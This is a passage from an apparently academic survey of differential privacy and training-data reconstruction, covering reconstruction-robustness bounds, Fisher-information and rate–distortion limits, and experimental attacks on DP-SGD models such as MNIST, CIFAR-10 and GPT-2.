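To prove the bound 1 − f(κ), fix the known records and an attack R, and choose any reference record u. Let Q be the distribution of outputs when u takes the target's place, and let P_z be the distribution when the target's record is z. Let S_z be the set of outputs for which R's guess is within η of z. If the target's record is z, the attack succeeds with probability P_z(S_z).

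1. Swap the record. Run the same attack on an output from the dataset that contains u. The guess lands within η of z with probability Q(S_z). The two datasets differ in one record, so P_z(S_z) ≤ 1 − f(Q(S_z)).
2. Average over the prior. The attack's overall chance of success is the average of P_z(S_z) over the possible targets. The function 1 − f is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The chance of success is therefore at most 1 − f(q), where q is the average of Q(S_z).
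3. Compare q with the baseline. An output from the dataset that contains u is independent of the target. Whatever that output is, it leads to a guess that has at most a κ chance of being close enough to a random target. So q ≤ κ, and because 1 − f never decreases, the attack succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ).

The same steps work if Q comes from a dataset with the target's record removed, provided that f describes neighbours under the add-or-remove convention.

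The bound can be loose because it ignores the fact that a single guess cannot match two different candidates. Suppose the secret is a fair coin flip and ε = 1. The formula gives a bound of 1 − f(1/2) = 0.82, although no attack can guess the bit correctly more than 73% of the time. The proof applies f to S₀ and S₁ separately, as if each could be the best possible test for its own candidate. But the two sets cannot overlap, so an attacker who enlarges one has to shrink the other.

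### Why a large ε can protect a long secret

At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000. Whether that is alarming depends on how hard the secret was to guess.

| Secret | Baseline κ | κe^ε | 1 − f(κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin flip | 1/2 | Above 1 | 0.99998 |
| A four-digit number | 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 | 0.99995 |
| One of a million equally likely records | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
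| A nine-digit number | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000022 | 0.000022 |

The guarantee provides almost no protection for the coin flip, but when the target is one of a million records, an attacker still fails about 98% of the time, even with all the other data and unlimited computing power.

At ε = 10, differential privacy multiplies an attacker's chance of recovering a whole record by at most e^10, or about 2^14.4. The baseline chance of guessing a record of b random bits is 2^−b, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most about 2^(14.4 − b). For a one-bit record this limit is above 1, so it provides no protection. For 20 bits the limit is about 2%, and for 128 bits it is negligible.

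However, a strong limit for the whole record does not protect every part of it. Suppose a record has 128 random bits, and a mechanism ignores all but the first, which it releases by randomised response with ε = 10. An attacker reads that bit correctly 99.995% of the time but still has almost no chance of recovering the whole record. If the first bit is a diagnosis, the limit for the whole record does not keep it private. A designer therefore has to compute κ for the part of the record whose disclosure would do harm, assuming the attacker may already know the rest.

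Balle and colleagues extend the argument to approximate reconstruction of a record made of d numbers. If the attacker knows only that the record lies in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and success means a guess within η of it, then κ = η^d. For a 784-pixel picture and η = 1/2, κ is 2^−784, and κe^ε stays below one in a million until ε reaches about 530. In general, the chance of reconstruction shrinks exponentially with d as long as ε grows more slowly than d.

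Real images are not spread evenly over a ball, though. Anyone who has seen handwritten digits can rule out nearly all arrangements of 784 pixels, which raises κ and lowers the ε at which the guarantee stops being useful. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) examines how far this threshold falls. It measures privacy by a parameter ρ, which caps the Rényi divergence of every order α at ρα. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2. When a record has d largely independent coordinates, accurate reconstruction is impossible if ρ is far below d. If all the records lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the threshold moves to about s.

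Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also built an attack to check that the threshold is real. It targets linear regression with Gaussian noise added to the finished model's parameters. Before the noise is added, the parameters minimise the total error, so the gradients of all the records and the regularisation term sum to zero. An attacker who adds up the known terms can therefore infer the missing record's gradient, which points along the record itself. The noise makes this inference approximate, but with suitable training settings the attack still recovers the record, up to sign and scale, once ρ is far above d. A large ρ can therefore be safe for high-dimensional data, but only up to a point.

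### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

An upper bound alone cannot show how large the risk is, since the best real attack may succeed far less often than the bound allows. On MNIST, Balle and colleagues found that DP training with a large ε defeated their attack with almost no loss of accuracy. With stronger privacy, the attack produced realistic digits that were very different from the targets. The attack's failure could have meant either that the models were safe or that the attack was weak.

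Hayes and colleagues designed a stronger test, the prior-aware attack. The attacker has all the training data except the target, every noisy gradient from DP-SGD, and a shortlist of equally likely candidates, usually ten images, one of which is the target. When every example takes part in every step, the attack works as follows.

1. Subtract the known examples' clipped gradients from each noisy gradient, which leaves the target's plus noise.
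2. For each candidate, compute the clipped gradient it would have produced at each step.
3. Take the inner product of that gradient with the remainder. This measures how well their directions match.
4. Add up the inner products over all steps and guess the candidate with the highest total.

If every gradient has length C after clipping, the true candidate's inner product averages C² at each step, while the inner product for a candidate whose gradient is perpendicular to the target's averages zero. The noise in each inner product has standard deviation σC². After T steps, the true candidate leads by TC² on average, and the noise in each candidate's total has standard deviation √T·σC². Dividing the lead by this standard deviation gives √T/σ, which is also the Gaussian parameter μ of the whole training run.

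For ten candidates with perpendicular gradients and μ = 1, this attack picks the right one 34% of the time, compared with a baseline of 10% and a bound, 1 − f(κ), of 39%. No attack does better in this ideal case. The success rate stays below the bound because one guess can't match two candidates.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 to fine-tune the last layer of a network already trained on a larger image collection. At ε = 1, 10 and 100, the models classified 62%, 89% and 91% of test images correctly, compared with 94% for the best model without privacy. The attack's success rate came very close to the new bound at all three values. The older Rényi bound was trivial at ε = 10 and 100 because it allowed a success probability of 1. The attack also clearly beat the earlier gradient attack, which searched for an image without a shortlist. Some of the earlier attack's failures therefore occurred because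 it did not use the prior, rather than because the defence was strong.

In further experiments on MNIST, the gap between the attack's success and the bound widened as ε and the shortlist grew, but it stayed fairly small for ε below 10 and up to 1,024 candidates. When training uses random batches, the target's gradient appears in only a fraction q of the T steps. Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted the attack to sum only the highest qT inner products for each candidate, and its success was again fairly close to the bound. They also found that success can vary with the batch size at the same ε.

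These results are good evidence that the bound describes a real risk from an attacker who has a short list of candidates and sees every gradient. They are weaker evidence about attackers who see only the final model or must search millions of possibilities.

Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound for DP-SGD by drawing N samples from the output distribution without the target and using the κN samples with the highest likelihood ratios. With a million samples and κ = 10^−7, κN is only 0.1, so the estimate is useless. Kaissis and colleagues replace the sampling with an approximate formula for f that takes about 1.5 seconds to compute, even for very small baselines.

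### One formula for several kinds of attack

Kulynych and colleagues noticed that the proof hardly depends on what the attacker is trying to guess. The proof requires only a score between 0 and 1 for how well a guess fits the target. The bound 1 − f(κ) therefore covers three attacks that privacy guidelines usually treat separately.

In singling out, the attacker looks for a description that fits the target and nobody else in the dataset, such as "a Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin". The baseline for this attack is the chance that the best allowed description fits a random draw from the prior. For attribute inference, the baseline is the probability of the attribute's most common value, and for reconstruction it is κ. If all three attacks have a baseline of 10%, they have the same upper limit on their chance of success.

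The improvement over the baseline is at most 1 − f(κ) − κ. The largest value of this expression over all baselines is the total variation distance, so a designer can also set a limit without choosing a baseline. Kulynych and colleagues recommend this approach for high-risk releases. For other releases, they suggest baselines that match realistic attackers. A journalist who has researched a particular patient, for example, has a different baseline from someone guessing HIV status from its frequency in the general population. They warn that an organisation could choose an unrealistically low baseline to make a release look safer than it is.

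A more precise bound lets a designer add less noise for the same limit on risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify text by sentiment. They required that no attack improve on its baseline by more than 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. Calculating the noise from f instead of from Rényi DP let them add about 20% less of it, which raised accuracy from 52%, barely above chance for a task with two labels, to 70%.

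Both models achieved this through a tighter analysis, without giving up protection against membership inference. A limit of 15 percentage points at every baseline is equivalent to limiting total variation to 0.15, which keeps an attacker with even prior odds below 58% accuracy. A designer who cares only about secrets with a tiny baseline could reduce the noise further.

The three limits for the 2020 US Census release differ because of the same slack, falling from over 99 percentage points to 52 when the calculation uses f. Even 52 points is a large limit, since an attacker with a baseline of 24% could reach 76% if the trade-off curve were exactly Gaussian.

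Kulynych and colleagues also give a much more reassuring figure for the Census data, an improvement of under 0.001 percentage points for an attacker inferring a disease that affects one person in 10,000. This is hard to reconcile with the 52-point curve. If κ is 1/10,000, the bound must be at least 0.01 points above the baseline because 1 − f is concave, and a Gaussian curve with the same 52-point peak would put it about 1 point above. An improvement of 1 point would multiply the attacker's chance of success by about a hundred.

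The baseline may also be the wrong one for this example. Someone who always guesses "no disease" is right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that correctly identified every patient with the disease, and made no other errors, would improve overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Why the converse does not follow

Each of these theorems shows that if a mechanism satisfies differential privacy, then for any prior, error function and threshold, an informed attacker's chance of a successful reconstruction cannot exceed a limit computed from the baseline κ. This limit can be close to 1 when the secret was easy to guess or when ε is large.

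A low chance of reconstruction does not imply differential privacy. For example, a mechanism that always publishes the first bit of a 1,000-bit record raises the chance of recovering the whole record only from 2^−1000 to 2^−999, yet it violates (ε, δ)-DP for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

The trade-off function explains the asymmetry. As Kaissis and colleagues point out, f-DP limits the attacker at every false-positive rate, while reconstruction robustness for a particular prior does so only at the rate κ. Even the forward proof uses less than full differential privacy, because it compares only one reference record with the records that the attacker considers possible. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) exploits this with nearly the same proof for a prior confined to records within distance r of the reference record.

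Balle and colleagues do prove a converse under a much stronger condition. Take every pair of records z and z′, and give z a prior probability of p = 1/(e^ε + 1) and z′ the rest. If the mechanism limits exact reconstruction to probability γ for all these priors, then it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

δ = max{0, (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε}.

To prove this, consider an attacker who guesses z when the output falls in a set S and guesses z′ otherwise. With P and Q as the output distributions for z and z′, the attacker succeeds with probability pP(S) + (1 − p)(1 − Q(S)), which is at most γ by assumption. Multiplying by e^ε + 1 and rearranging gives

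P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε,

and this is the definition of (ε, δ)-DP. At ε = 1, for example, always guessing z′ is right 73.1% of the time. If no attack improves on that for any pair of records, the mechanism satisfies 1-DP with δ = 0. If attacks can reach 75%, the theorem gives δ = 0.07.

If an attacker has narrowed the target down to two known records, reconstructing it is the same as membership inference. Protection against reconstruction therefore implies differential privacy only if it holds against attackers who already know almost everything about the target. A test that uses one broad prior, such as all possible photographs, does not cover those attackers.

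### Attackers who know less

Most real attackers don't have every record except the target's. The bounds still apply to them if the target's record is independent of the others. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the bound of Kulynych and colleagues to an attacker who sees only the output, on the grounds that an informed adversary, who also has the other records, could ignore them and run the same attack.

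*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who know only the distribution from which all n records are drawn. If the target is a random member of the dataset, an attacker who makes one guess again succeeds with probability at most κe^ε. If matching anyone in the dataset counts as success, the bound rises to nκe^ε. The attacker may then succeed often without seeing any output. For example, if a value has probability 1/n, guessing it will match at least one of the n people about 63% of the time.

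Cummings and colleagues also prove that protection against these weaker attackers does not imply protection against informed ones. For example, suppose each person has a random string of bits and a mechanism publishes, for each position, whether the number of 1s in the dataset is odd or even. Someone who knows only the distribution learns nothing about any one person, but an informed adversary can count the 1s in the known records and recover the missing string exactly.

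Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, improve the pure DP bound and extend it to attacks on many people at once. Suppose a guess has probability p of being right before the release. An output can multiply the odds on it by at most e^ε, so its probability afterwards is at most

β = e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

For the coin flip at ε = 1, β is 0.73, the best success rate any attack can reach. For the four-digit number at ε = 10, it is 0.69, whereas 1 − f(κ) was 0.99995. When the possible values are equally likely, randomised response attains β, so no better bound that depends only on ε and p can hold for every mechanism.

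When an attacker has many targets, Swanberg and colleagues count the successful guesses, assuming that the records are independent. They prove that this count is no more likely to be large than the number of heads in a series of independent coin flips, with one flip for each target and a probability of heads equal to that target's β. Suppose an attacker tries to guess the random four-digit codes of 1,000 people, and ε = 5. With one guess per person, the attacker would recover 0.1 codes on average without the output and at most 14.6 with it. The chance of recovering 30 or more with the output is below one in a thousand. For (ε, δ)-DP, the bound has an extra term that grows with nδ.

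The largest ε that a designer can accept depends heavily on the prior. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest ε that keeps the improvement over p below 5% of the maximum possible improvement, 1 − p. It is 17.8 for a random nine-digit number and 2.37 for names in a collection of company emails, with priors estimated by a language model. For nine-digit passwords it is only 0.25, because people choose passwords such as 123456789 so often. This last figure is for the most common password, which has a prior probability of about 19% by the formula above. A test that plants random numbers in the training data would therefore greatly underestimate the risk to people with predictable secrets.

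Swanberg and colleagues tested how close real attacks come to these limits by fine-tuning GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets. Each secret was one of ten new tokens, with priors that imitated random numbers, passwords or names. The attacker saw only the final model and combined its predictions with the prior. For comparison, the researchers ran the best possible attack on a simplified mechanism that adds Gaussian noise directly to the secrets.

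The ideal attack almost matched the bound when secrets were equally likely, but fell short for passwords and names, so the bound is somewhat loose when the prior is uneven. The attack on GPT-2 came close to the ideal one at ε = 1 and ε = 100, but did much worse at ε = 10. Swanberg and colleagues suggest this is partly because the guarantee covers every training step, while the attacker saw only the final model, which may have forgotten secrets it memorised earlier.

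## How leaked information limits the accuracy of a reconstruction

Under reconstruction robustness (ReRo), an attack either succeeds or fails. For a height or a photograph, the size of the error may matter more. If the threshold is 2 cm, guesses that miss a person's height by 3 cm and by 10 cm both fail, although the closer guess shows that the attacker has learned more. Other researchers therefore bound the mean squared error (MSE) of a reconstruction, which is the squared difference between guess and truth, averaged over the mechanism's noise and the record's coordinates, such as the pixels of a picture.

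### Fisher information and the Cramér–Rao bound

Fisher information measures how much the distribution of outputs changes when the secret changes slightly. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) proposed it as a measure of what a trained model reveals about its data.

Let p(o; z) be the probability density of output o when the secret is the number z. The score is the derivative of ln p(o; z) with respect to z, and the Fisher information I(z) is the average of the squared score over outputs. If a mechanism publishes a height z plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the score is (o − z)/25 and the Fisher information is 1/25.

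The Cramér–Rao bound converts this number into a limit on how accurate a reconstruction can be. It applies to unbiased attackers, whose guesses R(o) average to the true value, whatever that value is.

1. The total probability of all outputs is 1 for every z, so its derivative is zero. It follows that the score averages to zero.
2. For an unbiased attacker, the average of R(o) equals z for every z. Differentiating both sides with respect to z shows that the average of R(o) times the score is 1.
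3. Because the score averages to zero, that product average is the covariance of the guess and the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a squared covariance is at most the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(R) · I(z).

The variance, which is also the MSE of an unbiased attacker, is therefore at least 1/I(z). In the example it is at least 25 cm², which means a typical error of 5 cm. An attacker who uses the published number as the height estimate achieves this minimum.

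For a record with many coordinates, Fisher information is a matrix. Hannun and colleagues define the Fisher information loss η as the square root of this matrix's largest eigenvalue. No unbiased estimate of any coordinate can have a variance below 1/η². Fisher information adds up across independent releases, so 25 noisy copies of the height would lower the limit on the estimate's standard deviation from 5 cm to 1 cm.

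Unlike ε, this loss depends on the actual record. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) computed it for individual training images and found that it varied enormously in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. In a network trained with DP-SGD, the CIFAR-10 images with the highest loss were hard even for people to classify, while those with the lowest were typical of their class. Because the loss values depend on the data, a developer should keep them secret.

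Fisher information can also disagree completely with differential privacy, because it measures only how the output's distribution responds to very small changes in a record. Suppose a mechanism publishes, without noise, whether someone is taller than 180 cm. For a person of 170 cm, a slightly different height would not change the output, so the Fisher information is zero. But the mechanism reveals a fact with certainty and violates ε-DP for every finite ε. The Cramér–Rao bound excludes this case only because it requires the output's density to vary smoothly with the secret.

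### A bound from ε, and the gap in 2023

Guo and colleagues also derived a limit on error directly from differential privacy. Take two values of the secret that are Δ apart, with output distributions Q and P. An unbiased attacker's average guess must change by Δ between them, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Δ² ≤ Var_Q(R) · E_Q[(P/Q − 1)²].

The last factor equals e^(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, and ε-DP keeps it below e^ε − 1. If the secret lies in a range of length L, some other possible value is at least L/2 away. Therefore

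MSE ≥ L² / (4(e^ε − 1)).

For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the bound on the mean squared error is 391, which corresponds to a typical error of almost 20 years. At this ε, an attacker may guess membership correctly 88% of the time.

For pixels between 0 and 1, the lower bound on MSE is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)). In 2023, Hayes and colleagues plotted it next to the errors of the best attacks then available and found a very large gap. The attacks needed the large ε values given earlier, 100 to 1,000 on MNIST and 1,000 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10. At ε = 100 the bound is already about 10^−44, so it stops ruling out a practically perfect copy at a much smaller ε than the attacks needed to make a recognisable one.

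A gap like this could mean that the attacks were poor or that the bound was loose. A single pixel published with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 shows how loose the bound can be. The Rényi divergence of order 2 between a black and a white pixel is 100, so the formula again gives 10^−44. The Cramér–Rao bound gives 0.01, which is the exact error of the best unbiased attacker. The formula is loose because it depends exponentially on the divergence between the two most distant pixel values, while the attacker's difficulty is telling nearby greys apart.

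### What unbiasedness leaves out

The age formula gives a typical error of 62 years at ε = 0.5, but someone who always guesses 50 is never wrong by more than 50 years. The bound doesn't apply to this guess because it covers only unbiased estimates, and a fixed guess of 50 is biased for every other age.

This flaw affects published results. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to separate 0s from 1s and added noise to its parameters. The Fisher lower bound on the MSE was above 1 for every training image, and they treated an MSE of 1 as perfect privacy. Bourne and Allison point out in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) that guessing a uniformly grey picture gives an MSE of at most 0.25. A lower bound above 1 therefore cannot hold for real attackers, who can guess grey.

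In another experiment, with far less noise, an attack's reconstruction error fell below the Fisher bound on some images. Guo and colleagues suggested that the attack was strongly biased on images that were hard to reconstruct. The bound still ranked the images well, since those with the lowest bounds were also the ones the attack reproduced best.

They made this restriction because no limit on the error for a single record can hold against every attacker. As Guo and colleagues note in their conference slides, an attack that always guesses a particular record recovers that record perfectly without looking at the output. The average error over many possible records can still be limited for every attacker, because a fixed guess is right about only a few of those records.

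### Adding the prior

The van Trees inequality is a version of the Cramér–Rao bound for such averages. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, applied it to systems that turn a record into a list of features before sharing it. For one coordinate it reads

average MSE ≥ 1 / (average I(z) + J),

where J is the Fisher information of the prior, which is large when the prior is narrow. It holds for biased attackers too.

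Suppose heights follow a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so that J = 1/100. With noise of 5 cm, the smallest possible typical error is 4.5 cm, a little below the Cramér–Rao value of 5 cm. With noise of 100 cm, the Cramér–Rao value is 100 cm and the van Trees value is 9.95 cm. The van Trees value is right, since guessing the mean height gives a typical error of only 10 cm. Maeng and colleagues tested both bounds on artificial Gaussian data with 784 coordinates. An attack that used the prior had an error below the Cramér–Rao bound but not below the van Trees bound.

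No formula gives J for real photographs, so Maeng and colleagues estimated it from samples. The estimate can understate what an attacker knows, which makes the bound too high, and they recommend treating the bound as a guideline in that case. According to Bourne and Allison, when Maeng and colleagues smoothed the images only slightly, their own attack was more accurate than the estimated bound allows.

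For secrets with a limited number of values, such as a gene type or a telephone number, closeness may mean nothing and only an exact match counts. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, used Fano's inequality for these. Let X be a secret with M possible values, Y the output and t the attacker's probability of error. Then

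H(X | Y) ≤ h(t) + t · log₂(M − 1),

where h(t) is the entropy of an event with probability t. The right-hand side counts the bits needed to correct the attacker's guess: h(t) bits to record whether it was wrong and, if it was, at most log₂(M − 1) more to name the right value. The prior enters through H(X | Y), which is the secret's entropy minus the leaked mutual information.

A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits of entropy. If an average of 10 bits leak, Fano's inequality limits an attacker's chance of guessing the whole number to 33%. The limit is this high because a mechanism that publishes the whole number in 30% of runs, and nothing in the rest, also leaks 10 bits on average.

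Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi conclude that a tolerable ε grows with the logarithm of M, and give ε ≈ 23 for ten-digit numbers as an example. They are right about the growth, but the example is too generous. Here ε is an upper limit on the leaked information, measured in nats, and a ten-digit number has about 23 nats of entropy. Fano's inequality therefore places no limit on the adversary's success at ε ≈ 23. At half that ε, it limits the success rate to about 53%.

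In a test on medical data, Fano's inequality gave a tighter limit on an attacker's accuracy than ε did. The researchers trained a model to predict doses of the drug warfarin and considered an attacker who wanted to learn which of three types of a gene a patient had. The most common type has a frequency of 36.7%. With noise that gave ε ≈ 2, Fano's inequality limited the attacker to about 43% accuracy, while the general limit β for pure DP at ε = 2 is 81%. None of the attacks the researchers tried exceeded the Fano limit.

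### Ten leaked bits

Rate–distortion theory links leaked bits to the size of an error. Claude Shannon developed it for lossy compression, where it answers how accurate a copy can be if the sender may use only R bits. A mechanism that leaks R bits about a record is in the same position as the sender. If the record has m coordinates and differential entropy h, the Shannon lower bound on the total squared error is

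D ≥ (m / 2πe) · 2^(2(h − R)/m).

Differential entropy extends entropy to continuous quantities and is larger for records that are more spread out. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with variance v, the bound on the average error per coordinate simplifies to v · 2^(−2R/m).

If the secret is a single height with a standard deviation of 10 cm and R = 10 bits, the squared error can fall as low as 2^−20 of its prior value, about a millionth. The typical error is then a tenth of a millimetre. A mechanism that adds Gaussian noise of about that size leaks 10 bits and lets an attacker reach this limit exactly.

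If the record has 1,000 such coordinates, the same 10 bits can lower the average squared error only to 2^−0.02, or 98.6%, of its prior value, so by this measure the attacker has learned almost nothing.

All 10 leaked bits may concern just one of the 1,000 coordinates. The attacker then knows that coordinate to within a thousandth of its standard deviation and learns nothing about the other 999, so the average error is still 99.9% of what it was before the leak. By this metric, a mechanism that exposes one measurement almost exactly scores as more private than one that spreads the same leak over all of them.

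### A bound for trained models

Bourne and Allison apply the Shannon bound to DP-SGD. Their attacker is an informed adversary who sees the model's parameters after every training step and knows the distribution that all the records come from. The calculation requires the records to be independent.

1. Leakage. They bound the conditional mutual information γ, the number of bits that the training run reveals about one record to someone who has all the others. No reconstruction can contain more information about the record than this. At each step the target takes part with probability q, and the leak is at most the KL divergence between a Gaussian that is shifted with probability q and one that is never shifted. Adding up the steps gives a limit on γ before training starts, whatever the model's architecture. When every example takes part in every step, it is μ²/(2 ln 2) bits, or 0.72 bits for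 μ = 1.
2. Source entropy. They estimate how varied the images are from a sample, using a method that errs on the low side, and subtract a margin to reach 95% confidence. This addresses the weakness in the estimated van Trees bound, which could err in the attacker's favour.
3. Conversion. The Shannon bound combines the two into a minimum error.

About 44,000 examples are too few to estimate the entropy of a picture with 12,288 values. Bourne and Allison therefore rotate the pixels into new coordinates, which preserves squared error, and divide these coordinates into blocks of at most 32. They bound the error of each block and average the bounds. Because they do not know which blocks the leaked bits concern, they bound each block's error as if the full γ concerned that block.

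The user of the bound also chooses how to measure error. Pixel error compares two images point by point, so it can be large even when one image is just the other shifted slightly to one side. LPIPS, a perceptual measure, compares features extracted by an image-recognition network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. Bourne and Allison believe theirs is the first lower bound on LPIPS error.

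The table gives the smallest possible root-mean-square error as a percentage of the error of the best guess made without the output. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and ImageNette is a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

| Dataset | Error measured in | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 90.7 | 75.4 | 55.6 | 13.1 |
| MNIST | LPIPS | 90.8 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 16.9 |
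| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 88.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LPIPS | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 | 18.8 |
| CelebA | Pixels | 88.8 | 69.6 | 51.3 | 13.1 |
| CelebA | LPIPS | 94.4 | 80.1 | 58.8 | 17.4 |
| ImageNette | Pixels | 86.5 | 68.3 | 44.5 | 0 |

There is no LPIPS figure for ImageNette because the LPIPS network learned its features from the same photographs.

At ε = 8, training leaks about 2 bits per image, and the typical pixel error on MNIST is at least 50 grey levels out of 255. At ε = 16, it leaks 5 to 6 bits. A CelebA model trained at that level identified a person's sex from a photograph 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% without privacy, and no attacker could halve the average pixel error. On CIFAR-10, training at the same ε reduced accuracy much more, from 90% to 70%. At ε = 64, training leaks more than 30 bits, and every lower bound on the error is zero.

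### How much of the bound is slack

An attacker may still be unable to copy the images when the bound is zero. Bourne and Allison ran a version of the prior-aware attack on a model designed to be easy to attack, with the gradient equal to the image. The attacker had tens of thousands of other images from the same collection, instead of a shortlist containing the target, and guessed a weighted average of them. With a leak of 72 bits, where the bound is zero, the attack's pixel error was still 62% of the baseline on MNIST and 71% on CelebA. Part of this error comes from the attack's weakness, because no mixture of other people's faces closely matches a new face.

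To find the source of the gap, they built a mechanism that leaks as efficiently as possible. It has a codebook of representative images and publishes the index of the one nearest to the target. With 256 images in the codebook, it leaks at most 8 bits. The figures below are for MNIST pixels at 8 bits.

| Quantity | Error, % of baseline |
|---|---|
| Published bound, full leak charged to every block | 40 |
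| Bound for the codebook, each block charged only its own leak | 66 |
| Attack on the codebook | 69 |
| Attack on DP-SGD, every example in every step | 85 |
| Attack on DP-SGD, random batches | 92 |

Most of the traceable slack comes from treating every block as if it received all the leaked information, which adds between 10 and 33 percentage points across the tests. The Shannon bound adds at most about 3 points. The remaining gap to the DP-SGD attacks arises largely because a noisy gradient spreads its bits over every direction, whereas the codebook uses all its bits to describe the picture. A stronger attack might close some of this gap.

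Even with no leak, the pixel bounds reach only 87% to 91%, partly because the images depart from the Gaussian distribution for which the Shannon bound is exact. The safety margins in the entropy estimate and the artificial noise it requires also lower the bounds. The figures at ε = 1 are therefore about as high as this method can go, so they are weak evidence of how much training at ε = 1 reveals.

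### What an average error can hide

These bounds apply to the average error over all images, so individual errors can fall below them without contradicting the theorem. When the leak was 0.72 bits or less, between 9% and 40% of the individual targets had errors below the bound. A person therefore can't rely on the bound for their own photograph.

In the MNIST reconstructions with an 8-bit leak, the attack's average pixel error was 85% of the baseline, and most of the reconstructed digits that Bourne and Allison display are wrong. With a 30-bit leak, the error was still about 65% of the baseline, but all six displayed digits are right. If the secret is which digit someone wrote, the attack succeeded completely on these six examples, even though most of the pixel error remained.

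Fano's inequality similarly limits how accurately an attacker can identify the digit, which has 3.3 bits of entropy if all ten digits are equally likely. At ε = 8, the leak is 1.8 bits, so the attacker can identify the digit with at most 76% accuracy, while the pixel error must stay above 75% of its baseline. At ε = 16, the leak is 5 bits, which exceeds the digit's entropy, so the inequality no longer limits the attacker's accuracy on the digit, but the pixel error must still stay above 56% of its baseline.

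Other error functions would change the conclusion again. Under an exact-match rule, a guess of 50 for someone aged 49 is no better than a guess of 40. *$L_q$ Lower Bounds on Distributed Estimation via Fisher Information* (Chen and Özğur, 2024) extends the van Trees inequality from squared error to other powers of the error. A higher power puts more weight on large mistakes.

Bourne and Allison's method lets a designer measure the error on just one region or attribute, such as a licence plate, without recalculating the leak, but the limit on accuracy is then much weaker. At ε = 16, where 5 bits leak about a single Gaussian attribute, the guaranteed typical error is only 3% of the baseline, compared with more than 50% for the whole picture. A designer who knows which attribute is sensitive should use the limit for that attribute.

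## Which baseline separates a leak from a good guess

An attacker can reconstruct a record accurately without learning anything from it. In a neighbourhood where nearly everyone gives the same answer on race, that answer is a good guess for any resident, including those who never returned the form. To tell whether a release leaked a record, a researcher has to compare the attack's success with a baseline, the success the attacker could have had without the leak. In reconstruction robustness (ReRo), the baseline is κ, the success rate of the best fixed guess. Two newer definitions use other baselines, and an attack that looks like a serious breach under one baseline can look harmless under another.

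### Three baselines

The fixed-guess baseline κ depends only on the prior and on what counts as success, so it is the same for every attack.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, compare each attack with itself instead. Draw two datasets S and T independently from the same distribution, run the mechanism on S only, and let the attack R produce a reconstruction from the output. The mechanism is Narcissus-resilient if, for every attack,

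Pr[R(M(S)) matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(M(S)) matches T] + δ.

An attacker breaks this guarantee by producing a reconstruction that matches the real dataset but would probably not match a fresh one. The researcher decides what counts as a match, such as being close to one of the images in the dataset.

Reconstruction advantage (RAD), which Guerra-Balboa and colleagues introduced, keeps the target fixed and changes the record that the mechanism uses. Let Z and Z′ be independent draws from the prior, and let D_Z be the known records plus Z. Let a(Z) be whatever the attacker knows about the target beforehand, such as the label of a photograph. Then

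RAD = Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D_Z), a(Z))) ≤ η] − Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D_Z′), a(Z))) ≤ η].

Both terms measure how often the attack reconstructs Z. In the second term, the mechanism used Z′ instead of Z, so any success there came from background knowledge, luck or the other records. The attack becomes membership inference if a(Z) is the whole record, and attribute inference if a(Z) is only part of it.

### Testing the baselines on hard cases

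Cohen and colleagues imagine a collection in which each image is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2 and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. A dataset of 100 such images almost certainly contains the Mona Lisa, so if matching any image counts as success, always guessing the Mona Lisa gives a baseline close to 1. No attack can beat that baseline, even one that recovers a citizen's private photograph from every release. Under Narcissus resiliency, an attacker gains nothing by producing the Mona Lisa, because it matches S and T equally often. Recovering a citizen's photograph counts as a breach, because that photograph matches S and almost never matches T.

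The fixed guess can also be a misleading baseline when there is a single target. Suppose the target is the Mona Lisa half the time and a citizen's photograph otherwise, so κ is 1/2. An attack that recovers every citizen's photograph but never the Mona Lisa succeeds half the time, the same as always guessing the Mona Lisa. But the attack has a RAD of about 1/2, since it could hardly produce a citizen's photograph without that citizen's record, while the fixed guess has a RAD of 0.

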